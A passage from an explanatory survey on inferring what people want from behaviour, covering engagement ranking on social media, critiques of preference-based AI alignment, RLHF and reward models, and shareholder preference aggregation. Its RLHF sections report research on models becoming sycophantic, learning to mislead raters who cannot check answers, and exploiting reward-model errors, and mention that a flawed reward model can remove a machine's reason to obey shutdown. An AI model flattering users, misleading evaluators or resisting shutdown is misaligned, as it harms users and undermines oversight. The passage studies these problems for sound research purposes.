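where the first part counts items up to the point when system 2 has had enough, and the second counts the extra items that system 1 adds. The average net benefit to system 2 is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

because the extra items cost time and bring it no benefit. If this is negative, system 2 anticipates the loss and the user does not visit at all.

The next table applies these formulas with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

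| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0, because she stops visiting |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two middle rows apart. If it can change only moreishness, visits are longest at p = 0.83, when the user sees 15 items and gets no net benefit. If it makes the content any more moreish, she suddenly quits. In this model the platform only aims to make its users happy, so the harm comes from treating behaviour as preference and does not require a greedy company.

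Longer visits can come with a higher net benefit, even when the content becomes more moreish. Suppose v also rises with moreishness, from 1.5 at p = 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. The net benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 at 12 items per visit, and falls to zero at 24. A platform would need to know where it was on this curve, which it could not tell from the length of visits alone.

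The model is theoretical and assumes that users correctly predict their own average benefit. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about real users from an audit of Twitter (now X). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

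The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this: political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

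Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with what they said they wanted. The comparison also controls for whom people choose to follow, since the recent tweets all came from accounts they followed.

The effect on satisfaction is fairly small, though, and across all tweets people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking in general gives people what they don't want. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated each tweet in a survey instead of scrolling past most of them.

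### Stated preferences can mislead too

Platforms could instead ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and selecting the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The selection showed less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

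Users gave considered answers to a direct question, so impulse is not the only source of the bias. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately. Their pool of 20 tweets may also have contained few civil ones from the other side. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those that were not hostile, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more from their own side than before. That improvement depended on the researchers' own value judgement that less hostility is better.

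How people state their preferences also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from interviews about what people wanted with feeds built from settings they filled in by hand. Participants preferred the interview-based feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. With manual settings, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People filling in a form may not think of what matters to them, or may not know how a setting will affect what they see.

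People may also say what they think they ought to say. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, they asked the participants to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants built feeds of higher quality than a feed that maximised engagement, and found their own feeds more satisfying. They weighed accuracy and diversity against how entertaining and relevant the posts were.

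The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one. Of the 38 regular users of news on social media who passed the first checks, the researchers excluded only four for showing no gap, but they had recruited everyone from a site for paid survey-takers, who may not be typical users. Designing a feed for somebody else also removes one source of bias but introduces another, because many people would choose more serious reading for a stranger than they would finish themselves.

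### Preferences as a target for AI alignment

Researchers who train AI systems on human choices and ratings inherit all of these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach "preferentist" and attribute four assumptions to it: that people approximately maximise a utility function; that a rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility; that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together. Few researchers defend all four explicitly, but most approaches to alignment rely on at least two.

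One objection is that people cannot always measure their values on a single scale. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a job as a teacher and a job as a lawyer, and an extra $100 a year for teaching leaves her just as torn. If she were indifferent between the jobs, the extra money would make her choose teaching. No utility function can represent this, because if it gave the two jobs equal numbers, the raise would put teaching ahead. Her preferences can be represented by giving each job two scores, one for pay and one for meaning. If teaching scores 3 for pay and 8 for meaning, and law scores 8 and 3, raising teaching's pay score to 3.1 makes teaching better than it was but not better than law.

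She will still have to take one of the jobs. An observer who assumes she has a complete ranking will then conclude that she preferred the one she took, and may later advise her as if she had thought the other job worse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone deciding whether her father should move into a care home probably has no existing ranking of the options. She thinks about whether moving him would be kind, whether he would be safe and what she owes him. Philosophers call "kind" a thick concept because it both describes and praises an action. An AI system that learned only her final choice could not infer how she might choose if her father's health improved. Li similarly argues that if a preference is recorded without its reasons, we cannot judge whether it deserves to become a norm.

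Consistent preferences can still be unacceptable. A person who always prefers the crueller of two options can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that an agent can be rational without satisfying all of these axioms, so designers need not build systems that maximise utility.

They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant rather than try to maximise its user's satisfaction. Li suggests that nurses in a hospital may emphasise holistic care and doctors accurate diagnosis, while both accept principles such as respecting patients' autonomy and doing no harm. Averaging their preferences could obscure the differences between their roles, but a system designed around the shared principles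 could respect those differences.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the critics define the word too narrowly. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses it for everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and wants machines to remain uncertain about what that includes. Preferences in this sense cover kindness, duty and the woman's wish to stop buying pastries. The broader definition answers the complaint that preferences leave out values, but not the complaint about incomplete rankings. It also makes preferences harder to infer from the available data, since a click or a rating is at best weak evidence of what someone wants for the rest of her life.

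Another reply is that if the people affected negotiate the standards, the result depends on what they are willing to accept, which looks like a preference about standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that agreeing to a rule for good reasons differs from adding up who wants what, as a contract differs from an opinion poll. Even so, a designer would have to find out what people would agree to, and asking them would raise many of the same difficulties.

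Aligning an assistant with "the standards of a good assistant" also risks paternalism. The company could write those standards to suit itself, whereas a user's own preferences at least give her some claim against the company. Negotiation is meant to prevent this, but Li warns that it puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values. Communities with fewer resources for doing so could get systems that serve them worse.

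## Methods for keeping an inferred model tied to real people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers to the same question is better. A company can use this method to train a model to be helpful, even though helpfulness cannot be written down as a formula. The judgements provide information that ordinary behaviour does not, because the company chooses the options and can ask about cases that people would rarely meet on their own.

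### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from example conversations. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. The company then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. With two options, the logit formula turns the scores into a probability, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

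P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the likelihood of the whole set of comparisons, which is the product of the probabilities of the choices raters made. The formula treats raters who disagree with the majority as noise, although they may want something different.

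In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the ideal result of this step, which has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(c r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and c measures how hard training pushes for a high score.

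### Flattery

Raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. If agreeing answers score 1 higher than corrections and c = 1, the trained model will agree 73% of the time. If the original model agreed 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to 2.7%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on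 the rest.

These scores presumably reflect the raters' choices. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what raters preferred. But users are often right, and agreeing with them is not flattery when they are, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded both the answers and the users' claims in three sets of comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

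| Comparisons | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

A language model did the grading and matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples. The overall preference for agreement is small. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

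Models can also learn flattery before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers may train differently. Still, the result suggests that correcting the preference comparisons without changing the example conversations will not get rid of flattery.

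### What raters cannot see

A rater who reads a computer program without running it may miss a bug. If the rater believes the program works, they will prefer an answer that calls the program correct to an honest one that points out the bug. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that an evaluator who cannot observe the truth can at best reward answers that match their own best guess.

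How much this happens in practice is less clear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published in 2025, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer, but no better at the task. One task was to answer questions about a long story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right.

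Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how large the effect is in ordinary training. Their rerun shows how much better a model can do when both it and whatever scores it have access to the evidence.

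### Too much optimisation

A reward model can be right about most answers and still train a language model to give poor ones. The example in the next table is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), with invented scores. The language model gives a good answer 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.9 and a reward-model score of 0.54. It gives a mediocre answer another 49% of the time, with a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.36. The other 2% of the time, it gives a poor but impressive-looking answer, with a quality of 0.4 and the highest score, 0.64.

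| Training pressure c | Share of impressive-looking answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the scores rank the two common answers correctly. Harder training leads to the rare answer that the reward model overrates. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from such errors among the highest-scoring answers, and that a reward model is good enough to guide training if it ranks the best answers correctly.

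Asking people to rate answers throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a large reward model, called the "gold" model, in place of people and train a smaller one to imitate it. In a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a milder version, in which the gold score stopped improving but did not collapse. By the end of training, 41–66% of the gain in the smaller model's score had no matching gain in the gold score. They attribute the plateau to the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. It also helped to replace the score with the gold score on randomly chosen answers and to fine any that the smaller model had greatly overrated. With the expected fine held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of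 2% raised the trained model's win rate, as judged by a separate language model, by about 4 percentage points. The trained models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. No people rated their answers, so the experiment measures drift from a better reward model, which may itself differ from what people want.

### Keeping the goal uncertain

RLHF usually produces a single reward model, and training treats its scores as correct. An assistant could instead keep track of several possible goals and act cautiously when those goals favour different actions.

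Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to add a week's pastries to a woman's grocery order. It estimates a 70% chance that she is happy to eat them and a 30% chance that she is trying to stop. Asking her would interrupt her, which counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Action | If she is happy to eat them | If she is trying to stop | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Do not order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
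| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | −1 | 6 |

Asking is worth 5 units more than the best action without asking, or 4.7 if she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant doesn't need a rule requiring it to consult her, because its uncertainty makes her answer valuable.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this kind of situation as a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In CIRL she can gain by teaching the machine, for instance by walking past the bakery on the far side of the street to show that she dislikes it, and the machine can gain by asking questions or waiting. The method assumes that the machine has an accurate model of how she teaches. If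 it mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour, or the reverse, it will draw the wrong conclusion.

A year later, the same group applied the idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original environment)

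Suppose an engineer writes a reward of −1 per minute for a navigation app in a town without toll roads. The app behaves equally well there whether or not the engineer minds paying tolls, so the written reward is no evidence of the engineer's attitude to them. When the app moves to a city with toll roads, it should treat that attitude as unknown. An app that took the written reward literally would pay any toll to save a minute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, where the machine planned for the worst case and so avoided a dangerous kind of terrain that the written reward had not covered. Planning this way would also make it avoid a harmless shortcut that the reward had not covered.

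An assistant that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to ask, but a wrong model of her behaviour can make it confident too soon. In the pastry example, asking is worthwhile only if the assistant is less than 95% sure that she wants pastries. Suppose it starts out 70% sure and ignores temptation, assuming that she buys a pastry on 88% of visits to the bakery if she is happy to eat them and on 12% if she is trying to stop. Each purchase then multiplies the odds that she is happy by about 7.4, so after two purchases the assistant is 99% sure and stops asking. If she in fact gives in on 88% of her visits while trying to stop, the purchases are no evidence either way, and the assistant should have stayed at 70%.

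Ryan Carey made this objection in 2018, giving examples where an error in the machine's set of possible rewards removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. A designer can reduce the risk by including more kinds of human error in the model, or by requiring the machine to ask before taking certain actions, however confident it is. The second remedy makes the theory less elegant, but it doesn't depend on the model being right.

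### Reading several kinds of evidence together

People also correct machines, state what they want and answer surveys. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed treating each of these as a noisily rational choice. Someone who demonstrates a task is choosing from all the ways of doing it, and someone who pushes a robot arm aside is choosing from all the pushes they could have made, including none. The observer works out what each option would imply for the robot's behaviour, then uses the logit formula to calculate the likelihood of the choice the person made. The observer can then combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods.

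The next table does this for the woman and her pastries, with invented probabilities and equal odds at the start.

| Evidence | Probability if she is happy to eat them | Probability if she is trying to stop | Running probability that she is trying to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a pastry on three visits out of three | 0.9 each time | 0.7 each time | 32% |
| Deletes pastries from the assistant's order | 0.1 | 0.6 | 74% |
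| Tells the assistant she wants to cut down | 0.3 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Says in a survey that health matters a lot to her | 0.6 | 0.8 | 91% |

If she is trying to stop, the three purchases alone are misleading, and a single correction outweighs them all. Corrections are especially useful because she makes them when she can see what the assistant is about to do, and usually when she is away from the temptation.

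Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, once we know her goal, the pieces of evidence are independent. But she may tell both the assistant and the survey what sounds respectable, in which case multiplying the last two rows counts the same bias twice. If there is an 80% chance she would say she wants to cut down, whatever her goal, that row should leave the probability unchanged. The observer also has to decide how noisy each source is. Underestimating the noise in clicks can let a thousand careless clicks outweigh one considered instruction. The numbers in the middle columns are normative assumptions, and each added source requires more of them.

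Combining sources can nevertheless work well in practice. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained a program to play nine Atari video games from demonstrations and comparisons, without access to the game scores. In seven of the games, it beat a program trained only to imitate the demonstrations. Researchers can check results in a video game against its score, but people's lives have no equivalent score.

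### Learning what values mean and how people weigh them

None of these methods identifies which values a reward reflects. Two drivers may choose different routes because they disagree about how important sustainability is or about which route is sustainable. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates these two kinds of disagreement. The method starts with a list of named values and learns what each one means from experts who compare options on that value alone, for instance by judging which of two routes is more sustainable. It then infers from each person's choices how much weight that person gives each value.

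The example compares a short route through a congested city centre with a slightly slower motorway route that uses much less fuel. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver takes the motorway, even though they give efficiency more weight and the city centre is more efficient. From this choice, an observer can conclude only that the weight on efficiency is less than 2.67 times the weight on sustainability, because above that ratio the driver would choose the city centre. Observing more choices between routes with different trade-offs would narrow the range. The observer would learn nothing about the weights from choices in which one route is both faster and more economical.

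The weights also depend on the units. If the observer measured sustainability on a scale half as large, the same weights of 2 and 1 would give the city centre −4.6 and the motorway −4.8, so the city centre would score higher. Saying that someone cares twice as much about efficiency is therefore meaningless unless we also say how we measure both values.

The method assumes that people broadly agree about what each value means. That may be reasonable for fuel use, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. The method also adds values together with fixed weights, so enough of one can always make up for a lack of another. A person who would never break a promise to save time does not fit this model. The results come only from two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network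 inspired by Shanghai's, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. Still, a person can inspect and dispute a claim about how much weight she gives sustainability more easily than a neural network's score.

### Inferring values from other values

People have many values they never get a chance to show. Most people would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever had to remove one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an observer can predict such values because people value many things as means to other things they value. For example, an observer who knows that someone cares about her health and knows that scorpions sting can predict that she will not want one near her bed.

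The proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum, over the other outcomes it affects, of (expected value if o happens − expected value if it does not)

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Suppose a woman thinks that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. Having flu is worth −100 to her, and the injection itself is worth −1 because it makes her arm sore. The value of being vaccinated is then −1 + (−4 − (−10)), or 5, so she gets the injection. If she learned that she was already immune, it would fall to −1 and she would decline. A simpler model that gave vaccination a reward of 5 would explain her first choice equally well, but would keep recommending the injection.

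Inferring the reason for a choice is harder than predicting a choice from a known reason. She may have had the injection to protect her grandmother, or because her employer requires it, and these reasons lead to different predictions if the grandmother moves away or she changes jobs. The formula also uses her beliefs about the vaccine, which we can't separate from her values just by observing her behaviour. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, so we don't yet know how accurately a machine could infer values this way. Still, some structure of this kind seems necessary for predicting what people would want in situations nobody has faced.

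### Checking the result

A common test is to keep some choices out of training and see how well the model predicts them. This takes little compute, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites research in which a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of RLHF better than the other measures did. But two reward models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared two that each agreed with the gold model on 79.8% of held-out pairs. They asked the language models trained with each one factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

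| Reward model used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen | 97–100% | 10% |
| Built on Llama | 17–30% | 67–98% |

One reward model gave higher scores to confident details and the other to explanations of how to look something up, but neither checked facts. The held-out pairs came from language models not yet trained on these scores, so they contained too few of the answers that training would later make common. Testing on new answers from the trained model would catch more of these errors, but not a bias that raters share, because their held-out choices contain the same bias.

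Another test is to describe the inferred goal to the person, give examples of how an assistant would act on it, and ask whether she stands by it. This could expose the mistake about the pastries. But her endorsement is unreliable if she is misinformed. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking because he falsely believes that it is harmless, and who would sincerely endorse a model that lists smoking among his values.

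The assistant may also have influenced her judgement before she gives it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. In this and two related experiments, people rated flattering replies as higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more, though they gave these ratings immediately rather than after reflection. But someone who reflects after such a conversation starts out more convinced that she was right, so it would be better to ask her beforehand or also give her the other person's side.

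Later regret adds information that nobody had at the time. A user who enjoyed a chatbot's support in a quarrel may wish a month later that it had told her to apologise. But regret depends partly on luck. If the woman in the vaccine example skips the injection, she has a 90% chance of avoiding flu and will probably regret nothing. If she gets the injection, she still has a 4% chance of catching flu and may feel that she wasted her time. Researchers could average out much of the luck by randomly assigning people to two assistants and comparing how many regret following the advice, provided they also follow up people who stopped using their assistant.

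Waiting for regret is slow. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it, which is faster but depends on the quality of the simulation. Regret also fails as a test if the assistant has changed what the person wants. Researchers can guard against this by asking people beforehand what they would later count as a bad outcome. If someone later stops minding that outcome, the researchers would have to decide whether the person has learned something or has been manipulated.

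## Whether a group of investors has preferences, and what share prices show

A group may not act like one person with a single goal, even when every member is perfectly consistent. People often talk about what "investors" want as if a company's owners were one person, and an observer who infers a goal from a group's behaviour makes the same assumption.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each own a third of a company. It can aim for the highest profit, lower its emissions or give more to charity.

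| Shareholder | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Profit | Lower emissions | Donations |
| Ben | Lower emissions | Donations | Profit |
| Cara | Donations | Profit | Lower emissions |

Ana and Cara outvote Ben to choose profit over lower emissions. Ana and Ben choose lower emissions over donations, and Ben and Cara choose donations over profit. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the investors vote between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy.

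If Ana buys enough shares to hold 51%, the cycle disappears. The company's votes now follow a consistent ranking, but it is Ana's, and the other 49% of the shares have no effect on it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. Suppose a voting rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows any preference that everybody shares, and ranks each pair of options only by how people rank those two. Then there must be one voter whose preferences always prevail.

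Some disagreements do not produce cycles. If the three investors disagree only about how much to spend on cutting emissions, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle ideal wins a majority vote against any other amount.

### Consistent buyers with an inconsistent total

The same problem can arise when people buy things instead of voting. Two shoppers each have 10 to spend on bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and on Friday a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1. One shopper always buys four loaves and spends the rest on cheese. The other always buys four cheeses and spends the rest on bread.

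| | Monday (loaves, cheeses) | Friday (loaves, cheeses) |
|---|---|---|
| Bread lover | (4, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Cheese lover | (2, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Total | (6, 7) | (7, 6) |

Each shopper satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. But on both Monday and Friday, the pair spent 20 when their combined purchases from the other day would have cost 19. An observer who saw only the combined purchases would conclude that the buyer had contradicted herself.

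In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how few properties of individual demand carry over to a market. Their results concern excess demand, which is what people want to buy minus what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists the three properties that survive:

- small changes in prices cause only small changes in total excess demand
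- at any prices, the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell
- multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing.

Debreu proved that any function of prices with these properties is the total excess demand of some group of people with textbook preferences, as long as no price is too close to zero. Mantel found that much the same holds even if each person divides extra income among goods in the same proportions as before.

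The theorem lets the theorist choose who is in the market, so it shows what could happen, not what usually happens. It still means that an observer can't confidently infer what the people in a market are like from how the market behaves. Erratic market behaviour doesn't imply erratic people, and Kirman points out that a group that behaves rationally need not be made up of rational people.

### When a market acts like one person

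Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known condition under which total demand depends only on prices and total income. The economist Terence Gorman showed that everyone's Engel curves, which show how much of a good a person buys at each level of income, must be straight lines with a common slope. An extra dollar is then spent in the same way whoever receives it. The two shoppers do not meet this condition, because the bread lover would spend an extra dollar on cheese and the cheese lover would spend it on bread.

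Investors are unlikely to pass it either. Suppose a retired investor puts 20% of any extra money into shares and a younger one puts in 80%. Moving $1,000 from the retired investor to the younger one raises the demand for shares by $600, although total wealth and everyone's preferences are unchanged.

Economists often assume a representative investor anyway, an imaginary person whose choices would reproduce market prices. They can usually invent someone who would be content with the market's total consumption at today's prices. But Kirman warns that this person may respond to a new policy differently from the real population. The representative can also prefer one situation when everyone represented prefers another, as in a two-person example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984.

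Even a representative that fits the data may have a different kind of preference from the people it represents. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, consider people whose relative risk aversion (how strongly they dislike proportional risks to their consumption) stays constant as they get richer. Suppose two such people have risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8 and share every reward. If a representative gives their utilities equal weight, its risk aversion falls from 0.5 when the reward is 1 to 0.24 when the reward is 100, even though neither person's risk aversion changes.

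An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, found a similar problem when they simulated an economy of varied households. To explain the economy's totals as the choices of a single household, they had to give that household a utility function that was unstable or not concave.

### When shareholders would all want the highest market value

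In one important case, shareholders with different preferences would agree. Suppose a company can spend $100 now on a project that will pay $110 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. The payment is worth about $104.76 today, so the project adds $4.76 to the company's value. A patient shareholder will want the project, and so will one who needs money now, because she can sell some shares or borrow against them and still be better off.

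Economists call this Fisher separation, because the company's decision is separate from its owners' decisions about when to spend. Levit, Malenko and Maug (2024), in *Trading and Shareholder Democracy*, note that it holds only if markets are complete (people can buy or sell a claim on any future event that matters to them) and perfectly competitive (no company can influence prices). Otherwise, a shareholder in a car company who is about to buy one of its cars may want the company to charge less than the most profitable price, and a shareholder who works there may want higher wages.

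Agreement also depends on what the owners care about. In *Shareholder Preferences and Corporate Behavior*, Fox and Patel distinguish three kinds of investors. Some want only profit, some would give up some profit for social aims, and some want the company to serve their own private advantage. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should do what the owners want, which will generally be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He argued that owners with other aims could pursue them with their own money.

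Leaving charitable donations to shareholders works well. If a company keeps $100 that it might have donated, its shareholders can each give their share to a cause they prefer. Hart and Zingales (2017) accept this argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, but say that it fails when profit and harm come from the same activity. Walmart's shareholders could spend its profits from selling high-capacity gun magazines on gun control, but not selling the magazines might prevent more deaths for the same money.

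Their numerical example compares two policies for a company:

| Policy | Profit | Damage to others | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |

If the owners could repair the damage for $30, they should choose the dirty policy and pay for the repair, which would leave them with $120. If repairs cost $80, they would have only $70 left and should choose the clean policy. The break-even cost is $50, the profit that the clean policy gives up. Friedman's argument therefore works only if owners can undo the harm at least as cheaply as the company could avoid it.

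When nobody can undo the harm, Hart and Zingales assume that a shareholder who feels responsible for a decision gives the damage a weight λ between 0 and 1. She votes for the clean policy if

100 > 150 − 60λ

or λ > 5/6. That is a demanding threshold, because avoiding $60 of damage costs $50 in profit. If shareholders vote, the company will be clean when the median λ is above 5/6.

### How a takeover can reverse the owners' choice

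Suppose most shareholders would vote for the clean policy, so the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money could buy it, switch to the dirty policy and own a company worth $150. The company has 100 shares, and he offers $1.20 for each, or $120 for the whole company. He also announces that if he gains control, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $1.10.

Each small shareholder faces these outcomes:

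| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to the bidder | $1.20, and can buy back in for $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Keeps the share | A share worth $1.00 | $1.10 |

A shareholder does better by selling in both cases. Even one who would vote against the dirty policy sells, because her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome and she doesn't feel responsible for it. The bidder gains $30, but a bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for a company worth $100 once clean. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". An observer who treated the sales as revealed preferences would conclude that the shareholders wanted a dirty company.

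Such bids have largely disappeared in the United States. Court decisions have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and common takeover defences effectively require a vote. Hart and Zingales suspect some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise market value.

The argument assumes that people care about harm only when they feel responsible for it. As evidence, Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which 10–25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. This shows that people avoid having to make moral decisions, but it is only indirect evidence about shareholders.

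The assumption affects what share prices show. Hart and Zingales's shareholders pay full price for a company that somebody else made dirty, so its shares are worth $150 in total whether the average λ is 0 or 0.9. In the models they argue against, investors dislike holding such shares and pay less for them, so the price carries some information about their concern.

### Trading changes who votes

Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, a proposal they develop in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022). But people can buy and sell shares before a vote, and Levit and colleagues model what happens when they do.

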